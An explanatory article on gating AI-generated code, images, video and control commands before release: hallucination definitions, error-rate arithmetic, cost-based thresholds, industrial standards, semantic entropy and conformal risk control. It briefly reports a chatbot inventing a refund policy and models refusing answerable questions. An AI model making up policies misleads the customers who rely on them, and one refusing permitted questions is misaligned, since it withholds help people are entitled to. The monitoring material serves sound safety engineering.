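# Checking AI-generated code, images, video and control sequences before they are shown or run

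## What it means to check an output before release

A generative model is a computer program that produces new material in response to a request, such as a paragraph, a Python function, a picture, a ten-second clip or a list of commands for a pump. Some outputs are wrong, and these usually look as finished as the rest. An output gate is a step between generation and release that determines whether an output is shown or run, blocked, repaired or sent to a person.

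### The path of one output

After a model generates a result in response to a request, a checker examines it and returns a verdict or a score. The checker may be an ordinary program (such as a compiler), a second model, or a human reviewer. A gate then turns the verdict or score into an action, using a rule that its designer fixed in advance, such as "block anything that scores above 0.7". The gate can release the output, withhold it and return an error message, send it back for repair (often by prompting the model again), or escalate it to a person.

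OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes such a gate for a commercial image generator. A language model screens the request before the image is generated. A monitor, a model that can read both images and text, then checks the prompt and any images the user has uploaded. It also checks the finished image before the user sees it, and only this last check is an output gate. For video, according to OpenAI's *Sora 2* documentation, the company runs the output frames and a transcript of the audio through safety models. Both systems check for prohibited content rather than mistakes, but a check for errors such as six-fingered hands could run at the same point.

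A designer must also decide what happens when the checker fails. On Microsoft's Azure cloud, if the filter is offline or too slow, the request completes without filtering, and Microsoft's *Content filtering* page tells developers to look for an error message that indicates this. This default is defensible for a chat service but would be a poor one for a system that checks commands sent to a valve.

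### Flaws and hallucinations

A flaw is any property that makes an output unfit for its stated use, whatever caused it. A hallucination is a flaw in which the output contains plausible material with no basis in the input, the specification or the world. The difference is easiest to see in examples:

- **Code.** A function that calls a library routine which does not exist contains a hallucination. A loop that stops one item early is an ordinary bug.
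- **Image.** Asked to put a particular four-legged chair in a new room, the model draws it with five legs. The fifth leg is a hallucination, whereas a blurred but faithful chair is merely a bad picture.
- **Video.** A man walks behind a pillar and comes out in a different coat, which nothing in the earlier frames supports. A stutter in the motion is a flaw of the plainer sort.
- **Control sequence**, meaning an ordered set of commands or a controller program that changes the state of a physical process. A command to open valve 12 in a plant with eleven valves is a hallucination. A sequence that starts the pump before it opens the outlet names only real equipment and is still dangerous.

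Researchers define hallucination differently. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) counts code as hallucinated when it is well-formed and plausible but factually incorrect, impossible to run, or at odds with what the user wanted. This definition includes many ordinary bugs, and the paper acknowledges that the two remain difficult to tell apart. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word for a false picture of the world and treats a bad plan built on a correct picture as a different error. In one of its examples, a software agent is instructed to press "Submit" on a payment form that has only "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel" buttons, and it tries to click a submit button anyway.

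A gate has to stop both kinds of error, so the distinction matters less to its designer than to a researcher, but it does help in choosing a checker. A checker needs only a list of the plant's valves to catch the valve 12 error, while catching the pump that starts too early takes some knowledge of how the process behaves.

### What the checker compares the output with

Every check needs a reference to compare the output against, and Liu and colleagues show that the choice of reference can change the result. For example, a model receives a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a user asks where Holmes lives. The model answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address, which is true in the real world but wrong according to the passage. They therefore ask anyone who measures hallucination to state what the reference is, how much of it the model could see,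 and which source takes precedence when two disagree. Each claim in the output can then be judged true, false or unknown. A single false claim makes the output a hallucination, but the gate also needs a rule for unknown claims.

| Output | Usual reference | When there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Code | A specification, a set of tests, the documentation of the libraries it calls | The request is one loose sentence and nobody has written tests. A compiler can still reject code that will not build. |
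| Image | The prompt; for an edit, the original picture; for a real object, photographs of it | The prompt leaves most of the scene open. General knowledge remains, such as the number of fingers on a hand. |
| Video | The prompt, any source footage, and the clip's own earlier frames | The scene is fantasy, so an impossible movement may be deliberate. |
| Control sequence | The process specification, the list of devices and their limits, a model of the plant | Nobody has modelled the plant, or the model no longer matches the equipment. |

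No complete reference exists for open-ended questions, so Liu and colleagues recommend a bounded substitute from a specific date, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia. An output then passes if it agrees with the snapshot, including any errors in it.

Where a reference is missing or contradicts itself, designers fall back on indirect signals, which a wrong output can still satisfy. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, built a question-answering gate on three of them: whether repeated answers agree, whether rewording the question changes the answer, and how many of the answer's words appear in the supplied text. On ten questions whose two sources contradicted each other, the right response was to abstain, but the gate released seven answers from GPT-4o and seven from GPT-4o-mini. The models had picked one source and kept to it, so their answers were consistent,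 stable and traceable to the text. The test was small and used older models, but the mechanism does not depend on the model's age.

### Display and execution

An image or video affects people when they see it, and a warning label may not undo that effect. Clark and Lewandowsky's *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026) reports three experiments in which 673 people watched an AI-made video of someone appearing to confess to a crime or a moral transgression. Some were warned beforehand that the video was fake, but the videos still influenced viewers despite the warnings. Deceptive videos are a far more serious problem than errors such as a chair with five legs. Still, the result is a reason to check images and video before display, rather than release doubtful ones with a caption.

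Code on a screen does nothing until a machine runs it. A programmer can safely read a faulty function, and has to read it in order to mend it. So the gate can sit later, between the screen and the run, and it gains something by waiting, because by then the complete program, the installed library versions and the tests are all to hand. (Where a coding agent runs its own work as it goes, there may be no display at all, and the gate has to stand directly in front of the run.)

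Control sequences have to be checked even later, because whether "open valve 3" is safe depends on the level in the tank when the command arrives. A check made an hour earlier cannot account for that. Liu and colleagues note the same dependence in software agents, where whether a claim is true can depend on what the agent has already done. A plant may therefore need to check the program when it is written and each command as it reaches the machine.

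### Counting the errors

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are flawed. The checker blocks 80 of the flawed outputs and 45 of the 900 sound ones. The 20 flawed outputs it releases are false passes, and the 45 sound outputs it blocks are false blocks. It releases 855 sound outputs and 20 flawed ones, 875 in all. Its coverage, the proportion of all outputs that it releases, is therefore 87.5%. The flawed share, the proportion of released outputs that are flawed, is 20 out of 875, or 2.3%.

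With a worse generator that gets half its outputs wrong, the same checker still catches 80% of the flawed outputs and blocks 5% of the sound ones. Of 1,000 outputs, 100 flawed and 475 sound ones get through, so 17.4% of the released outputs are flawed. The table also includes a better generator for comparison.

| Flawed before the gate, per 1,000 | 20 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False passes | 4 | 20 | 100 |
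| False blocks | 49 | 45 | 25 |
| Outputs released | 935 | 875 | 575 |
| Coverage | 93.5% | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Flawed share | 0.4% | 2.3% | 17.4% |

In general, let *p* be the proportion of outputs that are flawed before the gate, *c* the fraction of flawed outputs that the checker catches, and *b* the fraction of sound outputs that it blocks. Then:

flawed share = *p*(1 − *c*) / [*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)]

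A vendor's statement that a checker "catches 80% of errors" gives only *c*, and a buyer also needs the other two numbers to work out the flawed share. In the left-hand column, the gate behind the good generator blocks 65 outputs, of which 49 are sound, so a person who reviews the blocked outputs will see mostly false alarms. The table keeps *c* and *b* fixed when the generator changes, but they may change too, since the flaws that remain in a better model's work could well be the subtle ones.

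The meaning of a published failure rate also depends on what it is divided by. OpenAI tested the main version of ChatGPT Images 2.5 on prompts written to provoke violations. Of these prompts, 77.0% produced a safe picture, 21.9% were blocked and 1.09% produced an unsafe picture that reached the user. Unsafe pictures therefore made up about 1.4% of the pictures shown. The gap between the two rates is much wider for sexual content. Only 0.52% of those prompts produced an unsafe picture that reached the user, but the safeguards let so few pictures through that nearly 5% of those shown were unsafe. That 5% is unreliable because the percentages are consistent with a single unsafe picture from roughly 190 prompts. The results cover the whole set of safeguards, including refusals before generation, and do not represent ordinary traffic. They also do not give a rate of false blocks, which would require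 a test on harmless requests.

How low the flawed share has to be is a separate decision, and it depends on what a false pass costs.

### Checking a finished output and checking a stream

Language models write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and chat services usually show the text as the model writes it. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that if a checker needs the finished answer, the service must either hold the whole answer back or show it and withdraw it after the reader has already seen it.

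Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens at 50 a second and each check takes one second. If the service checks the whole output before showing any of it, the reader waits 21 seconds for the first word. If it holds and checks chunks of 200 tokens, the wait falls to 5 seconds. If it shows the text at once and checks in the background, the reader doesn't have to wait for a check but sees some text before it is checked.

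Cloud providers offer both arrangements. By default, Amazon's service holds each chunk until the scan finishes. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* also describes an asynchronous mode, which sends chunks immediately, so the filter can block only later ones. Microsoft offers the same choice and guarantees a stop signal within about 1,000 characters of the offending passage. Chunk size is adjustable. An example configuration from NVIDIA uses chunks of 200 tokens and carries over 50 from the previous chunk for context. Smaller chunks shorten the wait but require more checks, each on less text.

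Checking fragments can also reduce accuracy. Li and colleagues trained a checker on complete responses. When they applied it to unfinished ones, the proportion of harmless responses it let through fell from 93% to 63%, because it judged partial text as if it were complete. They also trained a monitor of the same size for partial text, which let 98% of harmless responses through and caught 97% of harmful ones, after reading 18% of the tokens on average. This monitor stops the stream once it has counted a set number of harmful-looking tokens. Raising that number produced fewer false alarms but more misses. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) describes a guard that estimates from the opening of an answer whether the rest is likely to be harmful.

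Factual errors are harder to catch in a stream than harmful language, because checking a fact usually means looking something up. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) note in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* that a single sentence can contain dozens of claims, each needing several searches. They instead trained a small classifier on the language model's internal activity to flag invented names, dates and citations as they appear, with almost no extra computation. Given one invented and one genuine item, the best version scored the invented one higher about 90% of the time, compared with 71% for a method based on the model's uncertainty. The labels behind those figures are imperfect because they came from another model with web search, which in a test with planted errors found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unaltered details.

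All of this suits prose, which a reader takes in gradually. It suits code and control sequences less well. Half a function will not compile, and a gate that releases the first three commands of a control sequence before checking the fourth may leave the machine in a state with no safe next step.

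## Deciding how much flawed output is too much

The acceptable percentage of flawed output depends on the use. Someone who asks an image model for ten sketches of a chair loses little if one of them has five legs. A dosing pump that receives ten commands, one of them wrong, may injure a patient. The method for setting the limit is the same in both cases, and it starts with working out how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

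### The cost rule

Let *w* be the cost of withholding a sound output and *L* the cost of releasing a flawed one. Suppose the checker estimates that a particular output has probability *q* of being flawed. Releasing it costs *qL* on average, because the output does damage only if it is flawed. Withholding it costs (1 − *q*)*w* on average, because the user loses something only if it was sound. Releasing is cheaper when *qL* is less than (1 − *q*)*w*, which rearranges to:

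release only if *q* < *w* / (*w* + *L*)

If a false pass is nine times as bad as a false block (*L* = 9*w*), the limit is 1/10, or 10%. If it is 999 times as bad, the limit is 0.1%. The limit depends only on this ratio, so a designer who cannot put a number on either mistake may still be able to use the rule by judging that one is about a thousand times worse than the other.

This is a version of a rule that Chow published in 1970 for programs that sort inputs into categories (classifiers) and may decline to answer. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) uses the more common form, which counts *w* against every withheld output, sound or flawed. The limit is then *w*/*L*, or 11.1% when *L* = 9*w*. That form suits a gate that sends everything it withholds to a paid reviewer, because the reviewer spends time on the flawed outputs too. When *L* is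 much larger than *w*, the two forms give almost the same limit.

The same arithmetic can set the penalty for wrong answers on a test. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) propose telling a model to answer only if it is more than, for example, 90% confident. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of error is below 10%. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a way to train models to answer or abstain according to whatever confidence target the request states.

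The hard part is estimating *L*. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer C$812.02 because its chatbot had invented a refund policy (PYMNTS, *Courts to Companies*, 2026). Suppose a withheld answer costs the airline C$8 because a human agent has to help the customer instead. If every wrong answer led to a payment of that size, the limit would be 8/820, or about 1%. If only one wrong answer in fifty did, the average cost of a wrong answer would be about C$16 and the limit would rise to 33%. Neither figure includes lost customers. Lloyd's of London has offered insurance against losses of this kind since May 2025, so a company could use a quoted premium as an outside estimate of part of *L*.

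### A limit on each output or on the average

The cost rule limits the risk of each output, not the average risk. Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, and the checker gives 900 of them a 1% chance of being flawed and the other 100 a 60% chance. Releasing them all would satisfy a 10% limit on the average, because about 69 outputs (6.9%) would be flawed, but it would also release 100 outputs that are each more likely than not to be flawed.

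With *L* = 9*w*, releasing all 1,000 outputs costs 69 × 9*w* = 621*w*. The cost rule withholds the risky 100, which loses 40 sound outputs, and releases the other 900, of which 9 are flawed. The total cost is 40*w* + 9 × 9*w* = 121*w*. Only 1% of the released outputs are flawed, far below the rule's 10% threshold.

Franc and colleagues proved that the best gate under a limit on average risk also compares each output's risk with a single cutoff. That cutoff is never lower than the limit and is often much higher, because safe outputs bring the average down and so allow some riskier ones through. A manager who writes "at most 10% flawed" as a limit on the average and an engineer who reads it as the cost rule may therefore have quite different gates in mind.

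The rule also relies on the checker's probabilities, but they only have to be accurate enough to put each output on the correct side of the threshold. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) correctly objects that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. But as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, a rule that answers only when confidence exceeds 80% gives the same result whether the true figure is 88% or 96%.

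### Flawed share, flaws per request and failures per hour

People use "error rate" for several different quantities, and a limit on one can be far too loose for another.

Flaws per request is the number of flawed outputs released divided by the number of all requests, including those for which the gate released nothing. The flawed share divides by the number of released outputs only. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) call the flawed share selective risk and flaws per request generalized risk. They recommend selective risk for telling a patient how far to trust a diagnosis that the system has accepted, and generalized risk for comparing systems across many thresholds.

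The flawed share of released outputs can rise even as the number of flaws released per request falls. The gate in the earlier example released 875 of 1,000 outputs, and 2.3% of those were flawed, which is 2 flaws per 100 requests. Suppose a stricter gate releases 10 of 1,000 outputs, 2 of them flawed. That is only 0.2 flaws per 100 requests, but a user who receives an output has a 20% chance of getting a flawed one.

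For machines, what matters is dangerous failures per hour:

dangerous failures per hour = requests per hour × flaws per request × fraction of flaws that are dangerous

How often a dangerous command gets through depends on how many commands the model issues, not only on the percentage that are flawed. If a model issues 200 commands an hour, 2% are still flawed after the gate, and one flaw in a hundred is dangerous, then 0.04 dangerous commands get through an hour, or about one a day. At 10 commands an hour, the same model and gate would let through about one every three weeks.

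The share of flawed outputs that pass the checker is different from the share of released outputs that are flawed. In *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric*, Sarmah, Li and colleagues (2024) at the asset manager BlackRock recommend starting from the risk that the people responsible for a system will accept. Their example is a tolerance of "only 5% hallucination". One of their methods turns this into a 5% false positive rate, meaning that 5% of hallucinated outputs pass. If the generator is poor enough, far more than 5% of the released answers could still be wrong, so someone who wants at most 5% has to limit that share directly.

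### Severity classes

A gate that counts every flaw equally treats a typing error in a comment like a command that deletes a database. The remedy is to sort flaws by their consequences and give each class its own limit. The cost ratios in this table are only examples:

| Class | Example | *L* | Limit on each output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic | A chair in a picture is slightly the wrong shade | *w* | 50% |
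| Ordinary | A function fails on an empty list | 9*w* | 10% |
| Serious | A script deletes customer records | 999*w* | 0.1% |
| Critical | A command vents toxic gas | No agreed price | No release on a probability alone |

An output has to meet every limit, but that isn't quite enough, because the expected losses from different kinds of flaw add up. Suppose an output has a 6% chance of an ordinary flaw and a separate 0.06% chance of a serious one. It meets both limits, but the expected loss is about 1.14*w* from releasing it and about 0.94*w* from withholding it. A careful designer would also check the total, or set each limit somewhat lower.

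Consequences also depend on what the system is allowed to do. In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates US national banks, issued a framework for examining banks' use of generative AI. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the framework has four illustrative tiers and scores each use on factors such as the consequence of a decision, whether anyone can reverse it, and how much the system does by itself. So a simple agent that can start payments may need stricter controls than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The framework singles out hallucinations about fees, rates and account status. The article mentions no numerical limit for any tier.

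The share of an answer that is correct is a poor guide to its class. In TechRadar's *AI's most dangerous answers are the ones that are 95% right*, the chief executive of Enhesa, a compliance company, describes a model that finds the main law on a question but misses a separate rule covering the other 5%. That omission can lead to a fine or a blocked product launch. Enhesa has a commercial interest in this argument, but the example is sound, because the omission belongs in the serious class however good the rest of the answer is.

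### China's 90% requirement

GB/T 45654-2025, the Chinese national standard for generative AI services offered to the public, requires at least 90% of a model's sampled output to be free of 31 listed risks (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025). The standard took effect in November 2025. GB/T standards are formally only recommended, but Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy, notes that they become obligations in practice when regulators refer to them in enforcement.

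The requirement applies to a model's raw output, not to what users see. If 10% of that output were flawed, the most the standard permits in its test, the gate in the earlier example would cut the flawed share to 2.3%.

Most of the 31 risks concern prohibited content, such as incitement, discrimination and defamation. Two concern errors and apply to services with higher safety needs, including automatic control and medical information. One is content grossly inconsistent with common scientific knowledge or mainstream perception, and the other is content that isn't grossly wrong but cannot help the user.

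Under the test method in Appendix B of the standard, the provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions. An assessor draws at least 1,000 of them at random, and people judge the model's answers. The assessor also draws at least 1,000 questions for which the answers are checked with keyword lists and classification models. The model must reach 90% in both checks.

The question bank must hold at least 50 questions for each of 17 political and discrimination risks, and at least 20 for each of the other 14 risks. Ordinary users mostly ask about other things, so the result doesn't estimate how often they would see a flaw.

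The test is also a weak check on accuracy. Questions about the two error risks may make up only 40 of the 2,000, so a draw of 1,000 would contain about 20 of them. A model could get all 20 wrong and still score 98%. Providers must separately take technical measures to reduce errors, but there is no numerical target. A service used for automatic control must also have protection that matches its risk.

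The requirements also limit excessive caution. The model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

### Failure bands and acceptance sampling

Industrial safety engineers start from the accident and work backwards. IEC 61508 is an international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable systems that prevent accidents, such as an emergency shutdown. An overview by the standard's publisher, IEC (2022), gives the example of a hazard that would kill one person about every ten years. A safety function that reduces the risk by a factor of 80 makes this about once in 800 years. Engineers decide what frequency is tolerable, calculate the reduction they need, and read off one of four safety integrity levels. Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* lists the corresponding failure rates:

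| Level | Risk reduction | Probability of failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour, in continuous use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 to 100 | 0.1 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 2 | 100 to 1,000 | 0.01 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 3 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 0.001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 4 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 0.0001 to 0.00001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ |

These figures are far from 90%. The model described earlier issues 200 commands an hour, and one flaw in a hundred is dangerous. If nothing else stood between its commands and an accident, no more than one command in 200,000 could be flawed for it to meet even the loosest figure for level 1. A gate that catches 80% of dangerous commands reduces their number by a factor of five, which falls short of level 1.

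A gate that catches 95% gives a factor of 20, but that alone wouldn't earn it a level 1 rating. The standard also covers systematic failures, such as software errors and specification mistakes, which a measured catch rate can easily miss. A British study described in IEC's overview found that specification was the primary cause of 44% of 34 incidents involving control systems. A gate will pass a faulty command if its reference contains the same mistake.

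Acceptance sampling is a method used in manufacturing to decide whether to accept a whole batch after inspecting part of it. ISO 2859 is the international standard for doing this by counting defects. The buyer and supplier agree on a sample size and how many defective items to allow in it.

If a buyer inspects 100 items and accepts the batch when no more than 2 are defective, a batch with 1% defects passes about 92% of the time, and one with 5% defects still passes about 12% of the time. The supplier therefore risks having a good batch rejected, and the buyer risks accepting a bad one.

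China's 1,000-question test similarly judges a model from a sample. An output gate has to judge every item, so a sampling plan can't replace it, but a company could use a sampling plan to decide whether a new version of a model is good enough to deploy behind the gate. Manufacturers often set separate limits for critical, major and minor defects, and companies can do the same for generated output.

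### The dispute over fixed and cost-based limits

A fixed rate for everyone is easy to state and test, and it lets buyers compare products without first agreeing on the costs of flawed output. Kalai and colleagues make a related argument about tests of language models. They write that matching penalties to real harms would be impractical because harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. A stated threshold allows objective grading even if it is somewhat arbitrary.

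One objection to a fixed rate is that a level suitable for sketches of chairs would be dangerously high for valves. The rate can reasonably be treated as a minimum requirement, with riskier services adding their own protection, as the Chinese standard requires. Those services still need another way to find their limit.

Some regulators have avoided numerical thresholds. The OCC ties controls to consequences. In July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement on accuracy in AI systems. According to Mondaq's critical commentary *Truth Isn’t A Factory Setting*, the statement excuses hallucinations as "technological limitations". Such an excuse does not help a designer choose a threshold.

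Limits derived from costs fit each use, but critics can fairly say the costs are guesses. In the Air Canada example, the limit ranged from 1% to 33% depending on one assumption. A company may also leave out harm to other people. Franc and colleagues note that the two costs may be in different units, such as minutes of delay and injuries.

One reply is that every limit already implies how much worse a false pass is than a false block. Someone who withholds any output with more than a 5% chance of a flaw is treating a false pass as 19 times worse, and it is better to state that figure so that others can challenge it. Another is that, where the harm from withholding output is too hard to estimate, the designer can instead set the highest acceptable flawed share and release as much as possible without exceeding it. Neither reply solves the problem of harm to outsiders, which is a good reason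 for a regulator to set *L*, or a minimum for it, in dangerous uses.

Others would compare the machine with the people it replaces. A July 2025 draft on AI in drug manufacturing from PIC/S, an international organisation of medicines inspectorates, would require a model's acceptance criteria to be at least as high as the performance of the existing process. Applying this rule requires knowing how well that process performs.

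Often nobody knows the error rate of the process being replaced. Even when the rates are equal, the new process can make many more errors because it produces more output. An engineer who writes ten control programs a year, with a serious error in one per hundred, makes one such error a decade. A model that writes 1,000 programs a year at the same rate makes ten a year. Comparing errors per year, separately for each severity class, accounts for this difference in volume, and measuring the old process is useful in itself. But matching a bad process doesn't make the new one safe, so this comparison works better as a minimum than as the whole limit.

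The strictest position is zero tolerance for some flaws. The same draft, known as Annex 22, bars generative AI from critical uses in drug manufacturing, according to *Annex 22* (2025), a summary on an industry blog. It allows generative models only in non-critical work with close human oversight, so the comparison rule applies to simpler models that do not change after deployment.

The objection to a limit of zero is that no real system achieves it. According to HSE, the British safety regulator, the lowest failure rate anyone can claim for a high-integrity safety system in continuous use is 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour. Under the cost rule, a gate that relies on probabilities would never release anything if the limit were zero. A ban also does harm if the remaining human process makes more mistakes than the AI would.

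The best reply is to treat "no tolerance" as a demand for a check that involves no probability, such as checking a command against the plant's list of valves. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, assigns a method of acceptance to each task in this way. In a trial on designing an aircraft wing spar, an AI-generated program for the part's geometry had to pass 23 fixed checks and did so at the first attempt. Some of the later stress results looked favourable, but there was not enough evidence that the calculation was sufficiently precise, so they went to an engineer instead of passing automatically.

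Fixed checks can show that a design meets a requirement as written, but the written requirement may leave out part of what the engineers meant. Tan treats this as a separate problem.

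## Scoring outputs and setting a threshold that keeps to the limit

Many outputs have no fixed check that settles whether they are sound. A compiler can't reject a wrong answer to a history question, for example. The checker gives such outputs a numerical score instead, and the gate releases those that score at or above a threshold. The score only has to rank most sound outputs above most flawed ones. It doesn't have to be an accurate probability, because the designer can set the threshold using outputs that people have already judged.

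### Four kinds of score

| Score | What it measures | Extra cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | How likely the model was to write exactly these words | Almost none, if the provider reveals them | Errors in wording that the model finds likely |
| Stated confidence | The model's own estimate that its answer is right | A few more tokens or one short call | Errors that the model rates as correct |
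| Agreement among samples | Whether the model gives the same answer each time | Roughly 3 to 20 more answers, plus the work of comparing them | An error that the model repeats every time |
| Judging model | Whether a second model accepts the output | One more model call | Errors that both models share |

A language model assigns a probability to each token as it writes, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. The product shrinks with length, from 60% for ten tokens at 95% each to 0.6% for a hundred, so designers often use an average per token instead. Both scores describe the wording rather than the meaning. A model may split its probability between "Ottawa" and "It's Ottawa", and then neither looks certain even though they mean the same thing.

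*Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compared two scores for deciding which GPT-3.5-Turbo answers to release: answer probability and agreement among repeated answers. At most 25% of released answers could be flawed. A single threshold on answer probability released 28% of answers and could not guarantee that limit. The same method using agreement released 78% of answers, and 18% of those were flawed.

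A designer can use the model's stated confidence as the score, either by asking the model how sure it is or by asking whether its own answer is true and taking the probability of "true". Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, tested a gate that treats this score as the actual probability that the answer is right. For a 10% limit, the gate releases every answer that the model rates at least 90% likely to be right. On trivia questions, the flawed share of released answers exceeded the limit because the models were overconfident.

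A judging model reads the request and the output and returns a verdict or a grade. It can compare the output with a reference if the designer supplies one. Otherwise it relies on its training, which may have taught it the same mistakes the generator makes. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which language models were much worse than people at spotting hallucinations. Those studies used models that are now old, so a designer should test a current judge on the kind of output it will grade.

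### Semantic entropy

Comparing repeated answers word by word would treat "Ottawa" and "It's Ottawa" as a disagreement. Semantic entropy avoids this by comparing meanings:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with enough randomness for its answers to vary.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. A small language model usually makes this comparison.
3. Work out the fraction *p* of the answers that falls in each group.
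4. Add up −*p* log₂ *p* over the groups.

*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026) gives the example of a model that names the capital of Canada as "Toronto", "Montreal", "It's Vancouver" and "The answer is Toronto". Grouping the answers by meaning puts 50% in Toronto, 25% in Montreal and 25% in Vancouver, which gives an entropy of 1.5 bits. The entropy would be zero if all four answers meant Ottawa. A gate therefore releases answers with low entropy.

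With ten samples, the gate needs ten answers and up to 90 comparisons (45 pairs, each in both directions). *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a substitute that takes less computation, a small classifier that estimates the entropy from the model's internal activity.

Li, Dai and Li tested the full method on three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Semantic entropy was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one in 66% to 78% of pairs, depending on the model and the questions. Guessing would give 50%. This is useful for ranking outputs, but many errors still get good scores.

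### Errors that the model repeats

If all four answers were "Toronto", the entropy would also be zero. *Semantic Energy* (2025) points out that entropy only compares an answer with the model's other possible answers, so a consistent mistake looks reliable. In one test by Li, Dai and Li, LLaMA3-8B gave ten identical outputs for about 12% of its hallucinations. No threshold on agreement can catch these without also blocking every answer that is both consistent and right.

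Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how much a model's answers vary, makes hallucinations with low entropy more common. *HACK* (2025) reports more of them at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1.

Rewording the question catches some of these errors. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reworded questions up to 30 times without adding any hints, and found that about ten rewordings were enough to sort most errors into types. If any rewording produces the right answer, they call the error a semantic illusion. If the model gives a confident wrong answer every time, they call it a confabulation. (The word is a trap for readers of this literature, because Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use it for arbitrary errors, which tend to vary.)

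Kim and colleagues then re-evaluated 14 published methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations. The detectors' warnings were strongest on answers that already expressed doubt and weaker on confident errors. This matters more as models improve, because when a model flags its uncertain answers, the errors left for the gate to find are mostly confident ones. Signals from inside the model worked better on the persistent errors than anything computed from its answers, but a company that rents a model through an online service usually can't access those signals.

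A designer can also change the model so that its errors vary more. Li, Dai and Li fine-tuned models to vary the phrasing of their answers more. In the best case, the chance that a wrong answer was scored as more uncertain than a right one rose from 73% to 84%, but most gains were smaller.

Changing the prompt can help too. Hintsanen's gate released seven of ten answers to questions with contradictory sources. When the prompt also told GPT-4o to abstain if the evidence was insufficient, the gate released none of them, but the model refused one of ten answerable questions.

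### Coverage against flawed share

Suppose people have judged 500 outputs and found 100 of them flawed, and the checker has given each a score between 0 and 1. The designer can then try different thresholds:

| Threshold | Released | Flawed among them | Coverage | Flawed share | Flaws per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 160 | 3 | 32% | 1.9% | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 250 | 10 | 50% | 4.0% | 2.0 |
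| 0.7 | 340 | 24 | 68% | 7.1% | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 420 | 50 | 84% | 11.9% | 10.0 |
| 0 | 500 | 100 | 100% | 20.0% | 20.0 |

A risk-coverage curve plots the flawed share against coverage and is a good way to compare scores. If 20% of the outputs were flawed, a random score would give a flat line at 20%, while a perfect one would keep the curve at zero until 80% of the outputs had been released.

A threshold read straight from the table may not keep to the limit on new outputs. For a 5% limit on the flawed share, the table suggests 0.8, where the share was 4%. But that 4% was only ten flawed outputs, and another 500 outputs might have had six or fifteen there. A designer who tries many thresholds and keeps the one that looks best will also tend to pick one that did well partly by chance. Conformal methods account for this when setting the threshold.

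### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control is a way of choosing a threshold so that the average success rate on new requests reaches a target. Loaiza-Ganem, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conf-Gen*, set out the rule and extend it to generative models. For an output gate it works like this:

1. Collect *n* requests of the kind the gate will handle, generate an output for each, and have people judge the outputs. This is the calibration set.
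2. Score every output with the checker that the gate will use.
3. For each possible threshold, count the successes. A sound output is a success, and so is any output that the gate would withhold. The only failure is a flawed output that the gate would release.
4. Take the least strict threshold whose average success is at least (*n* + 1)/*n* times the target.

With 500 outputs and a 95% target, the average must be at least 501/500 × 95% = 95.19%, or 475.95 successes. So 476 of the 500 must succeed, and at most 24 flawed outputs may pass. In the table, this gives a threshold of 0.7.

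The factor (*n* + 1)/*n* accounts for the new request, whose result is not yet known. Suppose the designer could use all 501 outputs, including the new one, to choose a threshold at which at least 95% of them succeeded. If the new output is no different in kind from the others, it is equally likely to be any of the 501, so its chance of success is at least 95%. The real threshold is at least as strict as this one, because 476 successes are at least 95% of 501 even if the new output fails. A stricter threshold can only add successes, so the guarantee also holds for the real gate.

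Small calibration sets leave little or no room for failure. With 19 examples and a 95% target, all 19 must succeed. With 10 examples, the rule requires 10.45 successes, which is impossible, so the gate must abstain on every output. A 99.9% target, such as a 0.1% limit on serious flaws, requires at least 999 judged examples, and with exactly 999 the gate must block every flawed output among them.

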